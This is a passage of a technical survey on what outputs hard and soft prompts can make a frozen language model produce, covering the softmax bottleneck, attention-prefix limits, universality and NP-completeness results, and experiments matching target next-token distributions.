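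KL = log(eʰ + 1 + e⁻ʰ) − 0.639.

The constant is the sum of p log p over the target. The terms in h from red and blue cancel because the target gives both tokens the same probability. The expression is smallest at h = 0, where it equals log 3 − 0.639, or about 0.46 nats. No hard or soft prompt of any length can get closer to the target.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the problem and stated it in general form in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They consider a table with one row per context and one column per token, filled with the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the hidden vector has fewer dimensions than the rank minus one, no setting of the weights gives the true distribution in every context.

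For a frozen model, the restriction is tighter because the output weights are fixed too. Every vector of log-probabilities the model can return lies in one fixed subspace with at most d + 1 dimensions, d from the hidden vector and one from the softmax normalisation. In the smallest GPT-2, that is 769 dimensions out of 50,257. The log-probabilities of a distribution chosen without looking at the weights will almost certainly lie outside this subspace.

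A lower bound on the loss can therefore be calculated before any prompt search. This is done by minimising the KL divergence directly over the hidden vector, without the prompt or the blocks. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima and gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to the true minimum. No hard or soft prompt can have a lower loss than this minimum. If a search ends near the bound, there is almost nothing left to improve. If it ends far above, the output layer alone does not explain the failure, and the cause lies in the blocks, the prompt's length or position, or the search.

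Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that the bottleneck also affects gradients. In GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and two other model families, 95–99% of the size of the gradient disappears as it passes back through the output layer. They regard this as a serious flaw in training. A soft search on a frozen model suffers less, because the lost part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in the hidden vector could produce. In the example, the model's probabilities at h = 0 differ from the target by 0.23, −0.47 and 0.23. Weighting these errors by the output weights 1, 0 and −1 and summing them gives a gradient of zero. The search stops there with a large error, which is the smallest possible.

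### Which tokens can come first

A second dimension solves the problem in the example. With output weights of (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for green and (−1, 0) for blue, the hidden vector (0, 2.08) yields logits of 0, 2.08 and 0. Since e^2.08 is about 8, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable output weights, two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For instance, if the tokens' weight vectors are spread around a circle, a long enough hidden vector pointing at one of them makes that token as probable as required.

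Training may not find such weights. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. For the largest vocabularies, up to 131,072 symbols, the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, even though two dimensions suffice in principle.

Which tokens a frozen model can rank first depends on its trained weight vectors. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) looked for tokens that no hidden vector can rank first in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. Such a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the one-dimensional example, green's weight of 0 lies between −1 and 1. For each token, their program either found a hidden vector that ranks it first or proved that none exists.

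Grivas and colleagues found that every token could come first in the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2 and BERT. In 13 of 143 translation models, some tokens could never come first, but these were mostly rare characters and fragments that a translation would hardly need. The problem is unlikely in high dimensions. With random weights and 10,000 tokens, they expect every token to be able to come first once there are more than about 30 dimensions. If a search for a single token fails on a modern language model, the output layer is therefore an unlikely cause.

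The order of several tokens is more restricted. With four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give an example in which a person would expect two particular words to lead. A jester wonders whether a woman or a king should get his first bow, and the text breaks off at "the jester decided on the". The next word should be "woman" or "king". But the weight vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, in which

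king + woman = queen + man.

The logits then obey the same equation. If "king" and "woman" both have a logit of 5, the logits of "queen" and "man" add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. As long as the equation holds, no hidden vector of any dimension can put "king" and "woman" above both of the others.

In real models, the equation holds only approximately, and Chang and McCallum extend their theorem to this case. Suppose the two sides differ by a vector of length at most 0.01 and the hidden vector has length at most 20. The two sums of logits can then differ by at most 0.2, so "king" and "woman" cannot both have logits of at least 0.3 while "queen" and "man" both stay below 0.2. "King" and "woman" can now both rank above "queen" and "man", but only by a narrow margin, though a longer hidden vector would allow a wider one. For this reason, a soft prompt meant to give two words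 equal probability may fail even if it could easily produce either word alone.

### Does ordinary text run into the bottleneck?

Yang and colleagues suspected that it does, because the next word depends on context in so many ways. After "north", the word "korea" is likely in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the limit on the rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, this lowered the perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. (Perplexity measures prediction error, and a model that always hesitated between 50 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 50.)

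The improvement does not prove that the rank was the obstacle. Chang and McCallum argue that the bottleneck theory cannot fully explain the gain, citing *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, which tested whether a higher rank goes with better predictions. Their own explanation is that several hidden vectors can point at "king" and "woman" separately, while a single vector has to point between them.

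A more recent measurement goes against the original suspicion. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted observed next-token distributions with logits of rank 2,560, the hidden size of a model with 2.8 billion weights. The fit matched those distributions far more closely than even the largest models did at the end of training, so the rank limit could not explain most of the models' errors on that sample. However, the output weights in the fit were chosen to suit the sampled contexts, whereas a frozen model's are fixed, and it is not known whether the fit would remain as good with many more contexts. The result also covers only distributions that occur in text, and made-up targets may not have the same structure.

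### What the final normalisation adds

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem is about the vectors that leave the last block. Nearly all current models normalise these vectors once more before the output layer. RMSNorm sets each vector's length to a fixed value without changing its direction, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The resulting vector can still point in any direction, but its length can no longer be chosen freely.

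Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that a model's logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, because the normalised vectors lie on a sphere that the output layer stretches and rotates. Each model has its own ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues measured how far outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss lay from each model's ellipse. Every output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other. Two models may give very similar distributions, but they will almost never give exactly the same one.

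The target (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) shows how much a fixed length can cost. Suppose the final normalisation sets the length of the hidden vector to 1:

| Hidden vector | Closest distribution | KL from target (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, any length | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.46 |
| One dimension, length 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) or its mirror image | 0.77 |
| Two dimensions, any length | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 0 |
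| Two dimensions, length 1 | (0.21, 0.58, 0.21) | 0.11 |

In two dimensions, the exact match required a hidden vector of length 2.08. With a length of 1, green can still be the most probable token, but its probability cannot exceed 0.58. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that a long enough hidden vector can make a suitable token arbitrarily probable, but the final normalisation prevents this by limiting the vector's length. Every frozen model therefore has a maximum probability it can give each token, though the learned scale may make this maximum very close to 1.

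The order of the tokens depends only on the direction of the hidden vector, so RMSNorm does not prevent any token from coming first. GPT-2's layer normalisation also adds a learned shift, which moves the ellipse away from the origin and may make some directions unavailable. The results of Grivas and colleagues do not quite settle which tokens can come first in GPT-2, because their program did not restrict hidden vectors to those the normalisation can produce. The lower bound on the loss from the convex problem holds in every case, since the normalised vectors are a subset of all vectors.

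The logits lie slightly inside the ellipse, because the normalisation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The blocks can produce any vector, including one close to zero, so the logits can in principle reach every point inside. With a constant of 0.00001, though, the vector's entries would have to shrink to about 0.003 for the normalised vector to fall to 71% of its full length. A soft search that reached such a point would have found an output that is mathematically possible but very far from the model's normal operation.

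### What a prefix can change in an attention layer

Most soft prompts precede text that the experimenter does not control, and the results on attention deal with this case. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from how attention computes its weights. At each position, it compares the query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into positive numbers, and divides each by their sum. A prefix adds a term to that sum but does not change the scores of the content tokens. If the prefix receives a fraction *a* of a position's attention, the position's other weights are all multiplied by 1 − *a*.

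Suppose "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "fresh" and 10% to "the". If a prefix takes half of the attention, these become 30%, 15% and 5%. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "fresh", and no prefix can alter this ratio. The output of the layer at that position becomes

new output = a × (value vector of the prefix) + (1 − a) × (old output).

A single prefix vector can therefore only pull the output towards a fixed vector. Several prefix vectors can pull it towards any mixture of their values, but Petrov and colleagues found that in practice the mixture hardly varied with the input.

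To see whether this matters, they trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning only a prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not reverse this. Another small model had learned four tasks and chose among them at random. A prefix could select any one of these tasks with at least 90% accuracy.

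The restriction is weaker in a model with several layers. The prefix alters the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so from the second layer on it can change which content tokens attend to each other. Petrov and colleagues tested this with a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks. With a prefix of twelve vectors, the model sorted the digits and then added one to each, a combination of two tasks it knew, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a four-layer model, the prefix reached 0% on this counting task, while a small change to the weights with the same number of adjustable parameters reached 92%.

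Petrov and colleagues suggest that a failed prefix can thus show that a model lacks a necessary skill. Their experiments support this for small, narrowly trained models, but tuning may also fail because the optimiser did not find a good prefix. They say it is unclear how far the limits apply to large models, which have learned many more skills that a prefix could combine. The argument also assumes the prompt comes first. Soft prompts placed after the text can attend to it, so the theorem may not hold for them.

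### A bound for a single attention layer

The self-attention control theorem of Bhargava and colleagues uses the same division of attention to test for unreachable outputs. It applies to one attention layer whose input is a fixed text and k prompt vectors, each of length at most Mᵤ. The target is one output vector for each position of the fixed text.

Take the layer's output at position i without any prompt, and let rᵢ be the part of it at right angles to the target vector. This part has to vanish, and only the prompt can cancel it. The target is unreachable if, at any position i,

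‖rᵢ‖ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α σᵥ Mᵤ / gᵢ and α = σ_q σ_k Mᵤ Mₓ / √d_k.

In words, no prompt works if the unwanted part is longer than the largest correction k prompt vectors can supply. The three σ's are the largest factors by which the value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector, Mₓ is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. gᵢ is the total attention score that position i gives to the fixed text before normalization.

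Let s be the total score that position i gives to the prompt. The fixed text contributes its old output times gᵢ/(gᵢ + s). No prompt vector can have a score above e^α or a value longer than σᵥMᵤ, so the prompt contributes a vector of length at most k e^α σᵥMᵤ/(gᵢ + s). To cancel the unwanted part, this vector must have length at least gᵢ‖rᵢ‖/(gᵢ + s). Both bounds have the same denominator, so the condition reduces to ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ kγᵢ.

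For example, suppose the unwanted part has length 4, σᵥMᵤ = 1 and gᵢ = 2. If α is 0.69, then e^α is 2 and γᵢ is 1, so no prompt of three vectors or fewer can reach the target. If α is 5, γᵢ is about 74 and the theorem no longer rules out even a prompt of one vector. The bound can easily become too loose to be useful, because it depends on e^α and α is a product of four quantities that may be large. Without the cap Mᵤ, the test could not show that any target is unreachable, but in a real model the normalisation before the attention layer supplies a cap.

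An output that passes the test may still be unreachable, and the theorem leaves out the residual connection and all the other layers. The theorem does not conflict with the surjectivity result, where the experimenter may also change the text that is fixed in the theorem.

### Universal transformers and trained ones

Other theorems seem to show that soft prompts can produce almost any output. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that outputs any sequence of N tokens when given a single suitable vector. Each entry in the vector encodes one token, and the transformer outputs the corresponding tokens in order. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, for example, the vector (0.3, 0, 0.6) encodes the fourth token, then the first, then the seventh. With this vocabulary, a single hard token could select at most ten sequences under greedy decoding.

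Several papers go further and prove universality, meaning that changing only the prompt can make a transformer approximate any function in a very broad class. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves such a result, and *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single attention layer with one head is enough. Petrov and colleagues mention their own 2024 follow-up, which proves that a transformer with certain pretrained weights becomes universal when given a prefix. They see no contradiction with their earlier limits, because such a transformer does not need to change its attention to compute a new function.

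All these theorems prove that some transformer exists that soft prompts can steer to any function in the class. The proofs can use whatever weights make this work, whereas a researcher with a frozen model has to use the weights that training produced. These universality results therefore show that the architecture does not rule out such control, but not that it is possible in GPT-2 or Llama.

Hu and colleagues also showed that if the queries and keys are too large, no algorithm for prompt tuning takes substantially less than quadratic time in the length of the input. This result assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems have no fast solution. Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, which refutes the strong version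 too. The lower bound on running time is therefore no longer supported, but this does not by itself supply a faster algorithm. The proof of universality and the fast algorithms that Hu and colleagues give for smaller queries and keys do not rely on the hypothesis.

Petrov and colleagues counted the different completions they could get from a trained model, LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and they did not claim to have found them all. Varying one soft vector can thus produce more outputs than trying every one-token hard prompt, but the number found is tiny compared with the roughly 10^45 possible ten-token sequences.

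## What has been proved about prompts made of real tokens

There are finitely many hard prompts of a given length, and under greedy decoding each gives one output. A model therefore cannot produce more different texts from these prompts than there are prompts, whatever its weights are.

### Counting prompts

Take a vocabulary that contains only "red", "green" and "blue". There are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 prompts of at most two tokens, including the empty prompt, but 27 texts of three tokens. At least 14 of these texts are therefore unreachable. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of prompts of at most k tokens is

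1 + V + V² + … + Vᵏ = (Vᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (V − 1),

which is smaller than Vⁿ, the number of texts of n tokens, whenever k is smaller than n. In GPT-2, prompts of at most nine tokens can reach no more than one in 50,256 of the ten-token texts.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to random sampling. If a text counts as reachable only when its probability is at least one half, each prompt reaches at most two texts, so the 13 prompts reach at most 26 of the 27 texts.

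If prompts can be as long as the text, there are at least as many prompts as texts, so a counting argument can't show that some texts are unreachable. Some may still be unreachable, because different prompts can give the same output. This happened with about a quarter of the one-token prompts that Petrov and colleagues tried.

The count also does not show which texts are unreachable, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose ordinary English carries 4 bits of information per token. A GPT-2 token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so there are about as many ten-token prompts as ordinary texts of 39 tokens. Counting therefore does not settle whether every ordinary text of that length can be produced by some ten-token prompt.

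The argument does not apply to soft prompts, because a single free vector can take infinitely many values. On a computer the number is finite but enormous. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits, as much as 786 GPT-2 tokens. Whether a trained model turns different vectors into different texts depends on its weights and does not follow from surjectivity in vector space.

### When an output becomes the next input

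Jiang and Haghtalab proved that if a model takes its first output vector as its next input, the second output vector lies within a constant C of the first, however long the prompt is. Their theorem does not exclude any pair of tokens. Suppose vectors have one dimension, C is 3, and the model outputs "red" for positive numbers and "blue" for negative ones. No prompt can produce 10 followed by −10, but the theorem allows 1 followed by −1, which also gives "red" then "blue". Jiang and Haghtalab cite this theorem when explaining that their main results do not cover ordinary prompting, but it applies to vectors, not tokens. The general limit for tokens comes from the counting argument.

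The obstacle is the lack of new input, not the feedback itself. Jiang and Haghtalab also consider a robot controller that receives its own past actions and a new observation before each action. They prove that suitable observations can produce almost any sequence of actions.

### Two questions that a prompt cannot keep apart

Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite set of questions with answers. A prompt solves the task if, when placed before every question, it keeps the average loss at or below a chosen value. The prompt's length may grow polynomially with the length of the longest answer. They prove that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of questions, every transformer has at least one possible set of answers for which no such prompt solves the task.

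The proof uses two questions of equal length whose answers begin with the same long text and differ only in the last token, "red" for one and "blue" for the other. Short prompts can produce only finitely many answers, so for some shared texts the prompt has to be long. The question then sits between a long prompt and a long shared text, and its share of the attention shrinks towards zero, so the model's distribution for the last token is almost the same for both questions.

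Suppose the probability of "blue" differs by at most 0.1 between the two cases. The probabilities of the two correct last tokens then add up to at most 1.1, so their product is at most 0.55². No prompt can therefore bring the average loss below −ln 0.55, or about 0.60 nats.

This may require extremely long texts. If attention scores range from −5 to 5 before the exponential, a single token of the question can receive as much attention as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, tokens of other text combined.

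Yu and colleagues contrast their incompleteness result with theorems that soft prompts are complete, but note that the settings differ. Hu and colleagues let the prompt vectors take any value, and other completeness theorems use transformers built for the purpose. When Yu and colleagues cap the length of answers, they prove that some transformer has a hard prompt for every set of answers, provided no question begins with another. A long enough shared text should also make the question's influence negligible when the prompt is soft and of fixed length, at least in models that normalise the input to attention. The incompleteness therefore seems to come more from allowing answers of unlimited length than from using real tokens.

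Soft prompts can also fail on short answers. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* constructs two examples that end in the same token and proves that no soft prompt of any length makes a given single-layer transformer fit both. However, a finite vocabulary need not be an obstacle if prompts can be arbitrarily long. *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) considers single-layer transformers with fixed weights that receive examples made from a finite vocabulary. No such transformer can approximate every continuous function without positional encoding, but some can with a suitable encoding, because the same token can then contribute differently at each position.

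### Short prompts and long prompts

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer, such as 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000, hardly changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough. The prompt's influence fades as the answer grows because it makes up less and less of the text that the model attends to.

The theorem does not rule out short prompts that produce long texts. The title of a poem, for example, may be enough to make a model recite it. The theorem is about how well the model predicts each token given the correct earlier ones, and after the first few lines the model can predict the rest almost as well without the title. Even a gain of 0.01 nats per token, over 10,000 tokens, multiplies the probability of the whole text by e¹⁰⁰.

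If a very long prompt makes the model give a certain answer to one question, the model will give that answer nearly the same probability for any other question of the same length with the same last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". For ten such questions with ten different answers, the average loss cannot fall much below ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is the loss from giving each answer a probability of one tenth. The effect would help a universal trigger meant to produce the same output for all inputs.

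Yu and colleagues prove that prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both faults, but only for particular transformers. They point out that no prompt helps a model that always gives the same output. The counting argument also still applies if the prompt is clearly shorter than the answer.

Longer prompts also need more examples, because the search has more ways to fit the ones it has. Yu and colleagues bound how far a prompt's success rate on those examples can differ from its rate on new ones. For a prompt of ten GPT-2 tokens, their formula requires about 94,000 examples to keep the difference within 0.1 with 95% confidence. It requires so many because the bound covers every possible prompt at once. A researcher who has already chosen a prompt needs only about 185 new examples for the same margin and confidence.

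### A test on competition problems

Yu and colleagues tried prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from the 2023 to 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step". The medium one was a hint condensed from the solution to the problem at hand, about a tenth as long as the answer. The long one contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved at the first attempt:

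| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

With ten attempts per problem, the order was the same. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, solved 76 problems without a prompt, 88 with the right hint and 80 with all the hints.

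The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the medium prompt contains much of the solution. For a problem about logarithms, it gives the substitution, the three linear equations to solve and the expression to compute. A fair test would need prompts of the same length without this information.

The results for the long prompt only partly fit the theory. In one case the model applied a counting method from another problem's hint to the logarithm problem, which is the kind of confusion Yu and colleagues expected. But all four models solved many more problems with 90 hints than with none, so the question still affected their answers. The prompt was probably too short to prevent this, at roughly nine times the length of an answer.

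The short instruction did not change the number of problems any model solved, with either one attempt or ten. This is surprising, since random sampling alone would normally change a few results. But Yu and colleagues report that the instruction usually made the first error appear later in the answer.

### Deciding whether a prompt exists

Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it may take too long. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a hard prompt of polynomial length solves a task is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Prompt search is in NP because checking a prompt only requires running the model. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem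 in the class.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a prompt search. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c).

Yu and colleagues build a transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause. The prompt sets a variable to true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text, and to false if the token is missing or very rare. For example, the prompt "a a a c c c" makes a and c true and b false.

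The question is the token for the first clause, and the correct answer lists the remaining clause tokens in order and then stops. The transformer takes each step only if the current clause is true. With "a a a c c c", both clauses are true, so it outputs the second clause token and stops. With "a a a", the second clause is false, so it does not stop. A prompt that produces the correct answer therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem. If the problem has a solution, such a prompt exists, unless the only solutions make all variables true or all false. A computer can easily check those two cases separately.

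This construction needs only one question with one answer, and the result also holds under greedy decoding. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, had already proved a closely related result. They ask whether any input makes a transformer encoder, which classifies a text instead of continuing it, give a chosen verdict. The difficulty depends on the length limit:

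| Limit on input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| n, written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| n, written in ordinary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

A length limit written in digits is much shorter than the inputs it allows, so the time needed grows much faster relative to the size of the problem's description. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. A problem is undecidable here if no program can give the right answer for every encoder in the class. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable if the encoder stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, but it can still be extremely hard. Establishing that no prompt of any length produces an output is therefore much harder than establishing this for prompts up to a stated length.

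### Worst cases and failed searches

NP-completeness means that, unless P equals NP, no fast method always finds a suitable prompt when one exists. A fast search's failure therefore doesn't, in general, prove that no such prompt exists. Yu and colleagues add that their hardness results concern finding the best possible prompt. Most gradient-based searches look only for a prompt that is better than its neighbours.

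The theorem does not show that typical searches are hard. Its proof builds a new transformer for every 3-SAT problem, while a researcher usually has one trained model and a target they care about. Finding the single most probable answer to a fixed prompt is also NP-hard in the worst case, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming, roughly, that the model already gives the best answers a reasonable probability. Jiang and Haghtalab likewise argue that worst-case hardness offers no meaningful protection against people searching for harmful outputs, who need to succeed only in some cases. Researchers have to measure how often a search succeeds on ordinary targets.

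P versus NP remains open, so a fast general method for prompt search could still exist. Lance Fortnow reported a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, but the NP-completeness proofs do not rely on that hypothesis, so they still hold. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily speed up prompt search, because translating a prompt search into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger.

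## Experiments that aim at a whole next-token distribution

The proofs don't establish how close a trained model can come to a distribution chosen without regard to its weights. *Distribution Prompting*, by Wang and colleagues, tested this by creating target distributions over the whole vocabulary and searching for prompts to bring a frozen model's next-token distribution as close as possible to each one. The models were GPT-2, Llama 3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama 3-8B.

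### Building the targets

To make a random target, the program draws a random logit for every token, then adjusts the logits by gradient descent until the entropy is close to a chosen value. Wang and colleagues covered entropies from zero to the maximum in steps of 0.05. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2.

Targets with the same entropy can have very different shapes. After the prompt "I love", Llama 3.2-1B returns a distribution with an entropy of 7.68 bits, as much as 205 equally likely tokens would have. A random target with this entropy looks nothing like it, because language models usually give a few tokens far more probability than the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore also built targets in which a few "outlier" tokens hold almost as much probability as the entropy allows. If there is a single outlier with probability m and all other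 tokens are equally likely, m follows from

−m log m − (1 − m) log((1 − m) / (V − 1)) = h,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and h is the entropy. With GPT-2's vocabulary and an entropy of 8 bits, m is about 0.55. The other 50,256 tokens then get about 0.0009% each.

Wang and colleagues also took targets from language models. They fed random token sequences to Llama 3.2-1B and used its next-token distributions, pairing each with a random target of the same entropy. They shuffled some of these distributions, so that the same probabilities went to different tokens. They also used distributions from other models, keeping only the tokens in both vocabularies and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

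### Which targets the searches came close to

In all four models, the loss for random targets first rose and then fell as the target's entropy increased. At low entropy, soft prompts for Llama 3.2-1B brought the loss close to zero, and the output had the right entropy. At higher entropy, the loss rose and the output became more spread out than the target. The loss fell again towards the maximum entropy. Prompts of other lengths gave slightly different losses but the same general pattern. Soft prompts generally came closer to the target than hard ones, with hybrids in between.

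Outliers lowered the loss at middle entropies, especially when a single token stood out. Model-made targets were also easier to match than random ones. With hard prompts, Wang and colleagues compared 100 pairs and found that the loss was consistently lower for the model-made targets and hardly depended on entropy. With soft prompts, shuffled targets and targets from other models were also easier to match than random ones.

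The shuffled targets help explain why model-made targets are easier. An unshuffled target has at least one prompt that produces it exactly, the one it came from. Shuffling removes this guarantee, but the shuffled targets were still easier than random ones, so part of the advantage must come from their shape, with much of the probability on a few tokens.

### Why middle entropies are hardest

Wang and colleagues reject training as the explanation for why the loss rises and then falls as the target distribution's entropy increases. Models with random weights show the same pattern. Training could make spread-out distributions hard to produce, because each training target is a single token and so has zero entropy. But if that were the cause, they argue, the loss should keep rising with entropy instead of falling again.

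The comparison with random weights is the better argument. Near the maximum, the loss has to fall whatever training does, provided the model can produce a nearly uniform distribution, because

KL(p, uniform) = log V − H(p).

If a target's entropy is half a bit below the maximum, a uniform output misses it by only half a bit. The fall is therefore not evidence against training as a cause of the rise. Models with random weights produce a curve of the same shape, so the shape doesn't require pretraining, though pretraining may still affect the height.

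Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformer architecture or the softmax. The small size of the hidden vector is a likely explanation, but this is an inference, not one of their findings. A target distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,256 free values, while the last hidden vector has 768. Five soft vectors contain 3,840 numbers, so the output layer is a tighter constraint than the prompt. Five hard tokens allow even less choice than five soft vectors, about 78 bits in total.

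By a rough calculation, 768 dimensions help little with a random target. Suppose the target's logits and the output weights are independent, normally distributed random numbers, and the target's entropy is one bit below the maximum. A uniform output would have a loss of one bit. The best hidden vector reduces this only to about 0.97 bits, because nearly all of the random pattern lies outside the dimensions it controls. For a target two bits below the maximum, the best loss is about 1.83 bits.

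The loss can't keep rising as entropy falls to zero, because a zero-entropy target is a single token, which the output layer can usually match closely. At intermediate entropies, a random target requires particular probabilities for hundreds or thousands of arbitrary tokens. Outliers make the target easier to match, because if one token has 55% of the probability and the rest are nearly equal, the hidden vector mainly has to produce one correct logit. Models with random weights have the same narrow output layer, so they should show the same curve.

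The limit also explains why the outputs were too spread out. If the hidden vector may have any length, then at the lowest possible KL divergence

KL(p, q) = H(q) − H(p).

This holds because, at the minimum, the output weights have the same average under the target p as under the output q, so the output's log-probabilities do too. In the earlier example with the target (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and a one-dimensional hidden vector, the best output was uniform. Its entropy of 1.10 nats exceeds the target's 0.64 by 0.46, which is the loss. The final normalisation restricts the vector's length, so the equality need not hold exactly in a real model. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess entropy to searches that failed to reach a lower-entropy output from their starting points, which also fits the observation.

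### Separating the model's limits from the search's

In these experiments the tuned prompt is the whole input, so its last vector is also the last vector of the input. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem then implies that for any given vector, there is a soft prompt that makes the blocks produce it at that position. Any remaining loss with soft prompts must come from the output layer, including the final normalisation, or from the search. The lower bound from the convex problem described earlier could help separate these two causes, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

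The search probably contributed, because it depended on the random start, used early stopping and, for hard prompts, did no re-scoring. Near-zero losses at low entropy show that the soft search can work well, but not that it works equally well on harder targets.

The model-made targets could measure how much of the loss comes from the search. If a random five-token prompt produced a target, then a five-token hard prompt with zero loss exists, and any remaining loss comes from the search failing to find one. Losses on random targets can't be interpreted this way, because nobody knows the lowest loss that a prompt could achieve on them.

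In a small enough model, one can try every hard prompt. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own random bias, so the model learned to estimate the bias from the flips it had seen. They looked for a prompt that would make the model predict the flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With two tokens, there are only 64 hard prompts of length six. None of them gave the best possible predictions, but six soft vectors did. The advantage of soft prompts here is therefore not due to an incomplete search of the hard prompts.

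An ideal predictor that starts by treating every bias as equally likely shows why. After one head in six flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/8, or 0.25, and after none it gives 1/8. Neither is 0.2, and a few more flips would still change the estimate considerably. A soft prompt can put the model in a state that no sequence of six flips would produce.

Soft prompts failed on another target, a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances. The model must infer which from the flips. Prompts of six vectors improved the predictions, but neither they nor prompts of 25 vectors made them optimal, whereas tuning all the weights did. Genewein and colleagues explain that a model trained on all biases typically has a single-peaked belief about the coin's bias, and a prompt can move or narrow that peak but not split it in two. After ten heads in a row, the correct probability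 of heads on the next flip is 0.80, while the ideal predictor without a prompt gives 0.92 (11/12).

Before the first flip, both predictors give heads a probability of 0.5. The difficulty is in how the predictions should change with later flips, which an experiment on a single next-token distribution would not test.

Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. It predicted flips of coins with random bias almost as well as possible, but its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. A low loss with a soft prompt is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about the target. An untrained recurrent network hardly responded to the prompts, so the random-weight control needs the same architecture as the model under test.

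### Prompts that imitate other prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, aimed at the distribution over whole texts that an existing prompt produces. They generated 100 texts from the original prompt and searched for another prompt that made the same texts as probable as possible. With the original prompt written as p*, the new one as p and the n texts as d₁ to dₙ, the estimated divergence is

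KL(p*, p) ≈ (1/n) Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)].

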